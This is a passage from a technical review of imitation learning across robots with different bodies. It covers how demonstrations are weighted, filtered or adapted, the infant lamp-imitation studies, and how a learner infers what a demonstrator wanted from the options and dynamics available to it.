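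This score controls how much the policy practices each motion, rather than which demonstrations it imitates, but it avoids part of the problem in EF-GAIfO. An unfamiliar motion gets practice because the policy fails at it, and loses priority only if the practice doesn't help. Pan and Zhao also choose a small share of the practice motions uniformly at random, so no motion drops out for good. The cartwheel in *BeyondMimic* is still difficult for this approach, because a stalled policy doesn't improve whether or not the motion is possible.

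Other systems don't try to make the distinction. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) describes sampling motions in proportion to how often the policy fails them. Under that rule, the policy would spend much of its practice on impossible recordings if the data contained many. *Distinguishing Imitation Error from Intrinsic Motion Learning Difficulty* (2025) ranks motions by a difficulty score and trains on the easy ones first, then adds the medium ones and finally the rest. This worked better than random sampling. EF-GAIfO also starts with a small part of the data and gradually adds more, so some of its advantage may come from the order of training rather than from its estimate of feasibility.

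Another option is to reward the learner for exploring unfamiliar situations. *MobILE* (Kidambi, Chang and Sun, 2021) trains several models of the dynamics and adds a reward bonus where their predictions disagree, which usually means the learner has little data there. The bonus offsets the discriminator's penalty, so the learner can leave the demonstrated path to explore. Price and Boutilier's grid learner was similarly optimistic about untested moves. *MobILE* assumes that the demonstrator and learner have the same dynamics, so it would need changes for different bodies. Attempting impossible motions can also damage a real robot, which makes EF-GAIfO's caution more reasonable outside a simulator.

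### Familiar but infeasible

The opposite mistake can also happen, because autoencoders sometimes accurately rebuild inputs that are nothing like their training data. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves this for linear autoencoders and shows it in experiments with non-linear ones. Suppose a learner always starts at 0 and moves between 0 and 1 metre, so its transitions are pairs like (0, 0.4) and (0, 0.9). These pairs lie on one line, and a linear autoencoder that compresses each pair to a single number can learn that line perfectly. It then rebuilds (0, 5) without error, although that step is at least five times as long as any the learner has made.

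The proof doesn't apply directly to EF-GAIfO, because its variational autoencoder is non-linear and adds random noise to the compressed numbers during training. Infeasible demonstrations received low weights in the point tests, which suggests that the problem was mild there. With a robot that has dozens of joints, the autoencoder can make this mistake in many more directions.

### Terrain and objects

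Takebayashi and colleagues acknowledge that EF-GAIfO mainly captures what the robot's body can do, but whether a movement is feasible can also depend on terrain, obstacles, contact and the position of objects. A robot may be able to lower its gripper by 20 centimetres at the edge of a step but not on flat ground, where the gripper would hit the floor. If the state describes only the body, the two transitions are identical and get the same weight.

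They plan to add camera images, depth measurements and other sensor data to the estimate. Pan and Zhao already give one of their policies a height map of the humanoid's surroundings, sampled at 400 points. Adding such a map to EF-GAIfO's autoencoder would let it distinguish the step from the flat floor, but it would also make more situations unfamiliar. A robot that had bent down safely on a hundred floors might then give a low weight to the same motion on a new one.

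## Weighting, discarding or adapting demonstrations

The simplest way to use feasibility scores is to train more on the demonstrations that score well, which amounts to discarding those with low enough scores. Other methods keep infeasible demonstrations but change them, or change how the learner follows them, so that the learner can do something similar.

### Turning scores into training data

One option is to draw transitions evenly from all the recordings and multiply each one's contribution to the loss by its score, as Takebayashi and colleagues do. Another is to use the scores as sampling probabilities, so that a transition with a score of 1 comes up twice as often as one with 0.5. If $w_i$ is the score of transition $i$, its probability is

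$$p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

In behavioural cloning, weighting transitions by their scores and sampling them by their scores give the same objective, apart from a constant factor. Cao and colleagues chose sampling because it wastes less computation. Training uses small batches, and with a weighted loss, a batch of low-scoring transitions barely changes the network. If only 1% of the transitions are suitable and batches of 64 are drawn uniformly, just over half of the batches ($0.99^{64} \approx 0.53$) will contain no suitable transitions. With sampling by score, most of each batch is suitable, as long as the other transitions have scores close to 0.

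In adversarial imitation, weighting the loss and sampling by score also differ because the weights apply only to the demonstrated half of the discriminator's loss. If every demonstration scores 0.1, weighting the loss leaves the learner with small rewards. Sampling divides each score by the total, so it treats the demonstrations exactly as if they all scored 1. It's therefore worth checking the raw scores before sampling, because a set of uniformly poor demonstrations would otherwise be treated as a good one.

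Suppose three demonstrations of equal length score 1, 0.5 and 0. Their shares of the training data are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Uneven shares give the learner less variety than the number of recordings suggests, and a common measure of this is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here it is $1.5^2 / 1.25 = 1.8$, so the three demonstrations are worth about 1.8 equally weighted ones.

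Unsuitable demonstrations can have a large total weight even when each one scores low. If 1,000 unsuitable demonstrations score 0.1 each and 100 suitable ones score 1 each, both groups have a total weight of 100, so half of the weighted training data comes from the unsuitable group. The effective sample size doesn't reveal this problem because it measures how evenly the weight is spread, not how good the data is. In this example it is about 364, more than three times the number of suitable demonstrations.

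One remedy is to discard demonstrations that score below a threshold. Another is to make the scores fall more steeply. Halving $\sigma$ in the tracking score squares every score, so 0.1 becomes 0.01, and the unsuitable group's share drops from 50% to 9%. However, this also lowers the score of a nearly feasible demonstration from 0.5 to 0.25.

Sampling by transition also favours long demonstrations. At equal scores, a demonstrator who takes 200 steps to do a task supplies twice as much of the training data as one who takes 100. This is unhelpful if the slower demonstrator is slow because of a limit the learner doesn't share. Dividing each transition's score by the length of its demonstration would remove the effect.

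### Spending a budget on new demonstrations

Researchers can also use the scores to decide whom to ask for more recordings. Cao and colleagues average the scores of each demonstrator's existing recordings, then choose the next demonstrator at random with probability proportional to that average. Demonstrator $j$, whose average is $\bar w_j$, is chosen with probability $\bar w_j / \sum_k \bar w_k$. If four demonstrators average 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, they would supply about 9, 6, 3 and 2 of 20 new recordings.

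In tests on the simulated swimmer that began with one recording from each demonstrator, the rule gave a higher return than asking everyone equally often, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Each demonstrator's average is initially based on a single recording, which is a reason to keep asking the low scorers occasionally, as the rule does.

A bigger concern is that the rule scores demonstrators only on feasibility. A demonstrator who repeats one easy motion gets a high average, even if the learner already has plenty of examples of it. Constrained demonstrators also score well, because all their recordings are feasible. Allocating the budget this way could therefore fill the training data with motions shaped by the demonstrators' limits, which the learner would then copy.

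### What filtering loses

On the swimmer, the demonstrations had an average return of 106, while the policy that Cao and colleagues trained with tracking scores reached 75. On HalfCheetah, the figures were 3,229 and 2,832. Cao and colleagues think the few feasible demonstrations may not have been enough to learn the best policy. That can't be the whole explanation, because on Walker2d the policy matched the demonstrations, 3,147 to 3,098, even though it had as few recordings from the closer demonstrators as on the swimmer. Some of the other bodies may have been capable of higher returns than the learner's.

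Filtering does more damage when the infeasible recordings are all of the same task. Suppose a one-armed robot learns from a two-armed one that recorded ten household tasks, 100 times each. The learner can copy nine of the tasks but cannot fold bedsheets. A filter keeps 90% of the recordings but leaves the learner with no data on folding. Low weights have nearly the same effect. If each folding recording has a weight of 0.01 and the others have a weight of 1, folding makes up about 0.1% of the total weight in training.

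The same can happen within a task when every recording from one group of starting positions is infeasible. An overall average doesn't show these gaps, so an engineer should total the scores separately for each task and each group of similar starting positions.

Judging each recording as a whole can also waste usable data. Cao and colleagues argue that a run with one harmful segment is useless to their imitation algorithm, which learns from complete runs. But a method that can work around the part the learner cannot perform could still use the rest.

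### Going around the impossible part

Price and Boutilier's detour search, which got a learner across a river on a grid, starts when the feasibility test rejects a demonstrated move. The learner searches its own model of the dynamics for a path of at most $k$ moves back to the demonstrated route. If it finds one, it no longer needs the demonstrator's term in its value equation, because its own moves connect the square to the valuable squares further along. Otherwise, it keeps the term and explores the area with a random walk, usually reaching about $k$ squares away. It repeats this on its next $n$ visits, and if it still hasn't found a way through, it drops the term permanently.

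Keeping the term during the search matters because the term makes the learner overvalue the square and return to it. In the river experiment, each step in the water had a penalty of 0.2 and reaching the goal had a reward of 1. Without the term, the learner had only its own experience of losing points in the water, so it stayed away. A learner with no demonstrator found the goal in only one of ten runs.

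The user has to choose $k$ and $n$ based on how long the detours are likely to be. With larger values, the learner finds more detours but also wanders more in places that may be costly or dangerous.

Lee, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *To Follow or not to Follow*, applied a related idea to robot arms. Their system, SILO, has a high-level policy that picks one of the next five demonstrated states as a target, and a low-level policy that moves the arm until the current state is within 2 centimetres of that target. If the arm gets there, the high-level policy receives a reward of 1 and picks another target. If it doesn't, the high-level policy receives no reward and the attempt ends, so it learns to avoid targets that are out of reach. SILO also discounts targets further ahead, which discourages the high-level policy from skipping states unnecessarily.

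The low-level policy can take several steps to reach each target, so the learner doesn't have to match the demonstrator's speed. A learner that covers at most 1 metre per step could follow a demonstration at 1.5 metres per step by taking two steps for each recorded step. The speed difference would have lowered that demonstration's replay and tracking scores.

Lee and colleagues tested SILO on three simulated tasks. In the first, the arm had to push a block along a demonstrated path that now had an obstacle in it. In the second, the learner had a shorter reach than the demonstrator. The third was furniture assembly. A version that always aimed for the next recorded state never succeeded, and one that skipped states at random succeeded about 20% of the time. SILO did better than both on every task. It was less reliable when it had to estimate the block's position from images. On the obstacle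 task, estimation errors near the obstacle stopped it from reaching the targets there.

When SILO can choose from only five states, it can't get past five or more unreachable states in a row. It also tends to keep the learner within the demonstrator's limits, because it earns a point for every demonstrated state it reaches. On the five-by-five grid, following the whole demonstrated path earns 8 points before discounting, while cutting the corner with a diagonal move skips one square and earns 7.

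### When nobody recorded the situation

SILO needs a demonstration to follow. *Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control for General Imitation Learning Losses and Embodiment Transfer* (Chen, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) addresses how to imitate a demonstrator with a different body in situations the demonstrator never showed. The method estimates what the demonstrator would do with its own body, then chooses the learner's actions to stay as close as possible to that behavior. In the paper's illustration, the learner imitates a slower robot that can walk over barriers.

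The recordings leave some doubt about what the demonstrator would do, and the method assumes the worst. It sets up a game between the learner's policy $\hat\pi$ and an estimate $\check\pi$ of the demonstrator's policy:

$$\min_{\hat\pi}\ \max_{\check\pi \in \Xi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{loss}(\hat S_t, \check S_t)\right]$$

Here $\hat S_t$ is the learner's state at step $t$ under its own dynamics, and $\check S_t$ is the estimated demonstrator's state under the demonstrator's dynamics. The set $\Xi$ contains the policies that match the recordings on chosen features, such as the average time spent on rough ground. In the game, the estimated demonstrator follows whichever policy in $\Xi$ is worst for the learner.

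Suppose the loss is the distance in metres between the learner and the demonstrator, and the recordings fit equally well with a demonstrator that passes 1 metre to the left or right of an obstacle's centre. A learner that always goes left is 2 metres away if the demonstrator goes right. If it picks a side at random, the average distance at the obstacle is 1 metre whichever side the demonstrator takes.

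There are far too many policies to compare them all, so the algorithm starts with a few for each player, solves that smaller game, adds each player's best reply, and repeats until neither player can do better. Because the algorithm is pessimistic, the learner's expected loss can't exceed the value of the game if the demonstrator's true policy is in $\Xi$.

In one set of grid simulations, the demonstrator always moved as intended, while the learner's moves went wrong 10% to 50% of the time. In a second set, the learner faced 20 to 60 obstacles that the demonstrator didn't. In both sets, the learner stayed closer to the demonstrator than it did with maximum margin planning, an older form of inverse reinforcement learning and the only method used for comparison.

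The method requires the demonstrator's dynamics as well as the learner's, and in these tests both agents moved among a limited number of states. The loss also compares the two agents at the same step, so it penalizes a faster learner for arriving early, as the tracking reward does.

### Correcting for the shape of the body

Sometimes the learner can do the motion, but its measurements don't match the demonstrator's because its limbs have different lengths. Hudson and colleagues give the example of a tall student in a fitness class who has no trouble copying a short instructor's jumping jacks. A discriminator given the height of their hands could easily tell the two apart and would penalise the student for being tall.

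SILEM corrects the learner's measurements before the discriminator receives them. These measurements, called skeletal features, include joint angles and the positions of the hands relative to the torso. SILEM replaces each feature $x$ with $ax + b$, using a separate $a$ and $b$ for each. For example, one simulated humanoid had its hands 0.4 units from its torso, compared with 0.74 for the person it was imitating, so multiplying by 1.85 would make the distances agree. Nobody has to measure these distances, because SILEM learns the corrections during training. In each round, it updates the discriminator, adjusts the corrections to make the learner's features look more like the demonstrator's, and then improves the policy using the discriminator's output as the reward.

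The danger is that the correction could make bad walking look good. Hudson and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah by replacing the simple correction with a small neural network:

| | Reward from the discriminator | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network correction | 466 | −1,979 |
| Simple correction | 451 | 2,234 |
| Random policy | – | −1,555 |
| Demonstrator | – | 2,249 |

With the neural network, the learner scored slightly better with the discriminator but performed worse than a random policy. The simple correction isn't flexible enough to make a fall look like a stride. It could still hide a constant difference, such as a permanent stoop, but Hudson and colleagues penalised large corrections in the humanoid experiments, which should reduce this risk.

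Three simulated humanoids learned to walk from one recording of a person. One was a model of Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot, and another had a long right arm and a short left one. All three walked stably with SILEM but did not do so reliably without its correction. For the humanoid with uneven arms, SILEM scaled the left hand's position up and the right hand's down, as one would expect if it was correcting for the difference in arm length.

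A correction like this assumes that the two bodies' movements correspond in some simple way. Cao and colleagues tested DCC, a method that learns to translate states and actions between bodies, on their swimmer. DCC averaged a return of 5, compared with 31 for imitation without translation and 75 for their own method. They argue that no valid translation existed, so DCC distorted the demonstrations. The test put DCC at a disadvantage because it normally learns from random movements by both bodies, and here it had only finished demonstrations from one of them.

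### Turning two-handed demonstrations into one-handed ones

If a person folds a cloth with two hands, a robot with one gripper can reproduce few of the states in between, and scaling its measurements won't help. In 2023, Salhotra, Liu and Sukhatme, in *Learning Robot Manipulation from Cross-Morphology Demonstration*, proposed keeping only the result. Their system, MAIL, searches for a sequence of the learner's own actions $a_0, \ldots, a_{H-1}$ that leaves the object as the demonstrator left it:

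$$\min_{a_0,\ldots,a_{H-1}} \lVert s_{\text{goal}} - s_H \rVert^2$$

Here $s_{\text{goal}}$ is the object's final state in the demonstration, and $s_H$ is its state after the learner's last action. The search tries many random pick-and-place sequences, keeps the ones that end closest to the goal, and generates new sequences that resemble them.

Every attempt requires simulating the cloth, which is slow. Salhotra and colleagues therefore first trained a neural network to predict how the cloth moves, which ran at 162 frames per second instead of the simulator's 3.4. They searched for actions using this network, then replayed the best ones in the full simulator and recorded the results. These recordings served as one-handed demonstrations. The final policy took camera images as input and trained on both the demonstrations and its own practice, so it could improve on the demonstrations.

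MAIL was tested on folding a cloth and on hanging one over a plank. The demonstrations came from a program controlling two simulated grippers, so they lacked the variety of real human motion. MAIL outperformed all the other methods, by up to 24% on normalised performance. On folding, a reinforcement learning method that used no demonstrations came within 11%, but on the harder hanging task none of the others did well. On a real arm, MAIL's policies performed at about 80% on both tasks, close to their results in simulation.

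GAIfO did poorly on both tasks. The comparison somewhat favours MAIL, because MAIL's final policy trains on the task's performance measure while GAIfO relies on a discriminator. But GAIfO did much better with one-handed demonstrations, even imperfect ones, which suggests that the mismatch caused much of its poor results.

In Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's terms, MAIL has a single checkpoint, at the end, so its search doesn't account for any care the person took to keep the cloth off the floor. For longer tasks, Salhotra and colleagues suggest matching some intermediate states too. The learner must be able to reach these states, so they are usually ones where the objects are at rest. For example, one gripper can't move two objects at once, but it can put them in place one after the other.

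MAIL can't help a learner that is unable to reach the goal. Salhotra and colleagues give the example of a flimsy bag with two handles, which may take two hands to hold open. When the learner has more arms than the demonstrator, MAIL leaves the extra ones idle, so the learner copies the demonstrator's limit. The researchers acknowledge that this is inefficient.

### Retargeting human motion

Retargeting adapts poses one moment at a time. To fit a robot hand to a filmed human one, Liu and colleagues choose the joint angles $q_t$ at each moment $t$ that minimise

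$$\sum_{i} \lVert \alpha\, p_t^i - f_i(q_t) \rVert^2 + \beta\, \lVert q_t - q_{t-1} \rVert^2$$

within the limits of the robot's joints. Here $p_t^i$ is the position of point $i$ on the human hand, and $f_i(q_t)$ is the position of the matching point on the robot. The number $\alpha$ adjusts for size, and $\beta$ discourages sudden jumps.

How well a learner imitates a demonstrator depends on which points and directions the measure includes. *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms* illustrates this with planar jointed arms. One learner puts its tip exactly where the demonstrator's is, but the rest of its arm looks nothing like the demonstrator's. Another learner, with only two links, is the better imitation if the measure also includes the position and direction of each link.

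Liu and colleagues also blend the retargeted motion with a few recordings of the robot itself. They pair each moment of the human motion with a similar moment in the robot's recordings and train on averages of the two, moving the mixture toward the robot as training goes on. With 100 human and five robot demonstrations per task, the average success rates over two grippers and two robot hands were:

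| Training data | Pick and place | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Robot only | 55% | 65% |
| Robot and retargeted human motion | 80% | 70% |
| The same, with blending | 100% | 78% |

Each hand or gripper made only ten attempts per task, so the small differences on pushing may be due to chance.

The retargeting formula includes lengths and joint limits but not forces or balance, so a humanoid can match a dancer's pose closely and still fall over. Humanoid projects therefore retarget whole libraries of human motion, then filter them with a tracking policy or a set of physical checks. The 2024 teleoperation project described earlier removed about 15% of its motions this way.

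The published benefits are modest. The checks in *LIMMT* raised success rates by less than two percentage points. In *EGM*, a small hand-screened set was better training data than a much larger filtered one, so removing the motions that a robot can't track may matter less than choosing well among the rest.

Hudson and colleagues also tried retargeting with their simulated humanoids. They used their own implementation of an earlier method to convert the recorded walk to each humanoid's joints, then ran ordinary adversarial imitation. The results were much worse than SILEM's, perhaps partly because the earlier method matched only the hands and feet, while SILEM's features also included the elbows and knees. Later humanoid projects have had far more success with retargeted motion, so this result probably doesn't mean that retargeting works poorly in general.

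### Choosing between them

The choice between weighting, discarding and adapting demonstrations should depend on how much suitable data remains for each task and each group of starting positions. If a policy trained on the suitable recordings alone does the task well, it is better to discard the rest. They would add little, and a large number of them can dominate training even if each has a low score.

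If too few recordings are suitable, the learner can still use another recording, at a reduced weight, when its closest attempt at that recording completes the task. The replay and tracking methods already produce these attempts. Task completion is a better guide here than the tracking score, because an arm can follow a path almost perfectly and drop the object at the end.

If the attempt fails, the recording needs adapting, and the right method depends on why the attempt failed. When only a short stretch is out of reach, skipping states or searching for a detour is enough. When the bodies differ only in their proportions, correcting the measurements or retargeting the poses should work. A learner with fewer hands needs to search for new actions that achieve the same result. If no actions can achieve it, as with the two-handled bag, the remaining options are to change the robot or give the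 task to another one.

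## Separating what the demonstrator wanted from what it could not do

Feasibility scores don't help when the learner can follow every recording but the demonstrator has limits. The learner then has to work out which parts of the behaviour the demonstrator chose and which it had no choice about. Psychologists have tested whether infants do this when they copy adults. A machine can do something similar by comparing the recorded behaviour with the alternatives the demonstrator had.

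### Infants and the lamp

Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001), in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, showed 27 infants an odd way to switch on a lamp. An adult said she was cold and asked for a blanket, then leaned forward and pressed the lamp with her forehead. For 14 of the infants, she held the blanket closed with both hands while she did this. For the other 13, the blanket hung over her shoulders and her hands were free.

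The infants got to play with the lamp a week later. Of those who had seen her hands free, nine of 13 (69%) pressed it with their heads or tried to. Of those who had seen her hands occupied, only three of 14 (21%) did. (The 2001 paper gives the rates as 75% and 27%, but these look like slips, because its own test statistic fits the lower figures, which also appear in the better-known 2002 version.)

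Gergely and colleagues argued that infants expect people to use the most efficient action available to them. When the adult's hands were occupied, using her head was her best option, and an infant with free hands had no reason to copy her. If she used her head even though her hands were free, the infants may have concluded that the head had some advantage. Forgetting probably doesn't explain why fewer infants copied the occupied adult, because six of the 11 who didn't copy her pointed at her, often smiling or giggling.

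However, every infant also pressed the lamp by hand, and most of those who used their heads had used their hands first, so they already knew that the easy way worked. In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely later criticised the original account for explaining too much, since it treated both copying and not copying as evidence of the same principle. They proposed that infants take the demonstration as a lesson when the adult makes eye contact and calls their name. On this account, infants learn only that touching the lamp turns it on if the adult's hands are occupied, but also learn to use their heads if her hands are free.

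To test this, they had the adult address some infants and ignore others, who watched from a play area. Only the infants she had addressed copied her more often when her hands were free than when they were occupied. In a second experiment, the adult addressed the infants but stopped two centimetres short of the lamp, which stayed dark. Few infants copied her, so her attention alone wasn't enough to make them copy her.

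In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) offered a simpler explanation: an adult wrapped in a blanket looks strange and distracts infants from what she does with her head. They first replicated the original result. Then they had the adult, already wrapped up, play with another 15 infants for several minutes to get them used to the blanket. Her hands were just as occupied and the constraint was, if anything, more obvious, but 73% of these infants copied the head touch. This is hard to explain if infants copy only what the adult freely chose. In a second, less conclusive test, the adult's hands were free but red smiley faces stood on the table. Here 53% of infants copied her, which didn't differ significantly from either original condition.

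Another explanation is that infants copy more when the adult's posture matches their own. When infants lean forward, they steady themselves by putting their hands on the table, where the free-handed adult also put hers. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, describe experiments by Paulus and colleagues that support this. For example, infants copied often when the adult held a ball in each hand but rested her hands on the table. Some of the other conditions are harder to interpret. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, point out that a buttoned blanket sometimes hid the adult's free hands, so infants may have thought she couldn't use them. Posture also doesn't explain why infants copied an adult in a blanket they were used to.

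Heimann and colleagues found no difference between the two conditions at all:

| Study | Copied when hands were free | Copied when hands were occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely and colleagues | 9 of 13 | 3 of 14 |
| Beisert and colleagues | 10 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Király and colleagues, adult addressing the infant | 11 of 17 | 4 of 17 |
| Heimann and colleagues | 12 of 26 | 17 of 37 |

The adult in their study didn't shiver or say she was cold, so the infants had less reason to think that she needed both hands for the blanket. Age may matter too. In *Fourteen-month-olds adapt their imitative behavior in light of a model's constraints*, Gellén and Buttelmann (2017) found the original effect within individual infants, who each saw an adult both with free hands and with occupied hands. In *Rational imitation declines within the second year of life* (2019), they found no significant effect at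 18, 24 or 36 months, although older children copied more overall. A decline with age might explain why Heimann and colleagues' first group, which averaged 16.6 months, showed no difference, but their second group averaged 13.3 months and showed no difference either.

Buttelmann, Schieler and colleagues (2017), in *Infants' and adults' looking behavior does not indicate perceptual distraction*, tracked the eyes of 34 infants, who looked at the head touch about equally in both conditions. This counts against distraction, but only weakly, because the difference in copying didn't appear in their study either. The brain recordings in *12- to 14-month-olds expect unconstrained agents to act efficiently* (2020) support the original idea better, with signs of surprise when a person with free hands used her head but not when her hands were restrained. One-year-olds probably notice the constraint,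 but it is unclear how much it affects what they copy.

### Comparing the behaviour with the alternatives

A machine can make the inference that Gergely and colleagues attributed to infants, whether or not infants make it themselves. The machine needs the demonstrator's option set, meaning the behaviours available when the demonstrator chose the recorded one. Pressing the lamp by hand is in the option set of the adult with free hands but not of the adult holding the blanket.

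The usual model assumes that demonstrators tend to choose behaviours with higher returns but sometimes make mistakes. If $\eta_R(\xi)$ is the return of behaviour $\xi$ under reward $R$, and $O$ is the option set, then

$$P(\xi \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\eta_R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi' \in O} e^{\beta\,\eta_R(\xi')}}$$

The number $\beta$ measures the demonstrator's rationality. The demonstrator chooses at random when $\beta$ is 0 and almost always chooses the best option when $\beta$ is large. To compare rewards, the learner multiplies each reward's prior probability by the probability of the recorded behaviour under that reward, then rescales the products to add up to 1.

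On the five-by-five grid, the demonstrator followed the edge to the far corner in eight moves. Suppose it had one of two rewards. Reward A subtracts 1 for each move. Reward B subtracts 1 for each move and another 6 for crossing the middle square. The edge route has a return of −8 under both. The four-move diagonal crosses the middle, so its return is −4 under A and −10 under B. The two rewards start out equally likely, and $\beta = 1$.

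If the learner assumes that the demonstrator could have taken the diagonal, the edge route has these probabilities:

$$P(\text{edge} \mid A) = \frac{e^{-8}}{e^{-8} + e^{-4}} \approx 0.018, \qquad P(\text{edge} \mid B) = \frac{e^{-8}}{e^{-8} + e^{-10}} \approx 0.88$$

Reward B then gets a probability of $0.88 / (0.88 + 0.018) \approx 0.98$. Other assumptions about the alternatives give very different answers:

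| Assumed alternative to the edge route | Probability of the edge route under A | Probability of the edge route under B | Resulting probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-move diagonal | 0.018 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Eight-move route through the middle | 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.67 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first row wrongly assumes that the demonstrator could move diagonally, and that error alone makes the learner almost certain that the middle square is bad. In the second row, the demonstrator passed up an equally short route through the middle, which is mild evidence that it wanted to avoid the middle. The third row is like the adult whose hands were occupied. She could press the lamp only with her head, so her doing so is no evidence that she preferred it.

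Real option sets are larger. The demonstrator had 70 eight-move routes to choose from, and 36 of them cross the middle square. Including all 70 still gives B a probability of 0.67.

If the learner wrongly adds diagonal moves (down and to the right), there are 321 routes, and B gets only 0.69. This is lower than in the first row because B no longer explains the recording well either. A demonstrator that could move diagonally could have gone around the middle in five moves. The chance of the edge route is now about 1 in 1,600 under A and 1 in 700 under B, both lower than the 1 in 321 chance of picking it at random. When every reward under consideration makes the recorded route less likely than a random pick would, probably either the option set is wrong or the right reward isn't on the list.

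The result also depends on $\beta$. When the diagonal is the only alternative, lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 reduces the probability of B from 0.98 to 0.86, because a less rational demonstrator is more likely to have taken the longer route by mistake.

### Getting the option set wrong

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a person chooses from one set of options and the robot assumes a different set. In simulations, they mostly drew the two sets at random from a list of all the demonstrations that might be optimal. They measured the robot's regret, defined as the return it loses by learning with the wrong set instead of the right one.

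When the robot's option set and the person's both contained the best option, the expected regret from errors in the robot's set was zero under some conditions. Individual errors could still do harm, but others led to better guesses by luck. The most harmful errors occurred when the robot's set contained something better than anything the person could have chosen. The robot then interpreted the person's second-best behaviour as a deliberate rejection of the best, and could infer the opposite of what it should.

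In the grid example, the effect of an error depends on its type. If the learner wrongly thinks the demonstrator could have taken a 20-move route, the result barely changes, because such a long route is very unlikely under either reward. If the learner overlooks the eight-move route through the middle, the probability of B drops from 0.67 to 0.5, so it misses some evidence but isn't misled. But if the demonstrator had no alternative and the learner wrongly assumes a diagonal route was available, the probability of B rises from 0.5 to 0.98.

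Leaving out every option that the demonstrator may not have had can discard a warning. If the demonstrator could have taken the diagonal but went around, the middle square may well contain something to avoid. A learner that leaves out the diagonal would give that possibility only a 50% chance.

Random option sets probably also make the problem look milder than it is in practice. An engineer who doesn't know the demonstrator's options is likely to use the learner's instead. If the learner is more capable, this adds better options far more often than it removes them, and adding them is the more harmful error.

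The learner can instead treat the option set as uncertain. Suppose there is an even chance that the diagonal was available, and that otherwise the demonstrator had no alternative to the edge route. Averaging over the two cases gives the edge route a probability of 0.51 under A and 0.94 under B, so the probability of B is 0.65. The recording also lowers the probability that the diagonal was available from 0.5 to 0.31, since a demonstrator that could have taken it might well have done so. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots could look for implausible combinations of options and behaviour, then ask the person what the options were.

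### Estimating the demonstrator's dynamics

Listing every option is impractical for a robot arm, but the options follow from the demonstrator's dynamics. Herman and colleagues therefore estimate the dynamics and the reward together in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016). If $\theta$ describes the reward and $\phi$ the dynamics, the method looks for the values that maximise

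$$\sum_t \left[\log \pi_{\theta,\phi}(a_t \mid s_t) + \log P_\phi(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The first term measures how well the reward and dynamics together explain the demonstrator's choice of each recorded action. The second measures how well the dynamics predict that action's result. A simpler approach would fit the dynamics using the second term alone, then hold them fixed while estimating the reward.

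Estimating rewards and dynamics together makes better use of the demonstrator's choices. Suppose a delivery robot takes a long way around whenever the short way is wet. The recordings contain little direct evidence of what happens when it steps on wet floor, because it rarely does, but its detours suggest that it expects to slip. In tests on a synthetic problem and a transfer task, Herman and colleagues recovered more accurate rewards and dynamics from limited data by estimating them jointly.

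After inferring the reward, a learner with a different body can keep it and replace the demonstrator's dynamics with its own. A robot with better grip than the demonstrator would then take the short way across the wet floor.

The detours might also mean that the robot's owner doesn't want wet footprints in the hall. If the robot never steps on wet floor, its behaviour can fit both explanations. A few recordings of it crossing a wet floor without trouble would make the slipping explanation less likely. The method also needs the demonstrator's actions, so it can't use state-only demonstrations.

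### When the demonstrator is mistaken

A demonstrator chooses actions based on what it thinks they will do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine, in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), model a person's poor control as sensible behaviour based on wrong beliefs about the dynamics. They infer those beliefs, then use them to work out what the person was trying to do.

Suppose pressing a button moves a robot 3 metres, but the person at the controls thinks each press moves it 2. She wants the robot to go 6 metres, so she presses three times and sends it 9 metres. A method that assumes she understands the controls will infer that she wanted it to go 9.

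One recording isn't enough to correct this. Someone who believes each press moves the robot 4 metres and wants it to go 12 would also press three times. Reddy and colleagues therefore use training tasks with known goals. If someone asks her to move the robot 10 metres and she presses five times, she must think each press moves it 2 metres. The learner can then infer that she meant the three presses in the recording to move it 6 metres.

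The same estimate can help her while she is driving. The system works out where she expects each press to take the robot and chooses a command that takes it there, so each press now moves the robot 2 metres. Reddy and colleagues tested this with 12 people playing a spacecraft-landing game, and the players did better with the help.

The method assumes that the person's beliefs stay roughly the same between the training tasks and the recordings. People learn from their mistakes, so an estimate of their beliefs from the first day may be wrong by the second week. But some mistakes persist when people get no feedback, as in the pipette study by Takahashi and colleagues.

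### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

These methods all make assumptions about how the demonstrator turns its goals into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a learner can't infer both the goals and this process from behaviour alone, even if it prefers simple explanations and observes the demonstrator in every possible situation.

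We can divide an explanation of the demonstrator's behavior into a reward and a planner. The planner is a rule that maps any reward to the policy the agent would follow if it had that reward. A perfectly rational planner gives the best policy for the reward, while a human's planner might reflect impatience, forgetfulness or an inability to consider certain options. A planner and a reward together explain the demonstrator if the planner, given that reward, produces the demonstrator's policy.

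Many pairs explain any given policy. For the demonstrator on the grid, they include these:

| Planner | Reward | What a learner would do with this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the best route using four directions | −1 per move | Take the diagonal |
| Finds the best route using all directions | 1 point for each move the demonstrator would make | Follow the edge |
| Follows the edge whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything |
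| Finds the worst route using four directions | 1 point per move | Keep moving and never arrive |

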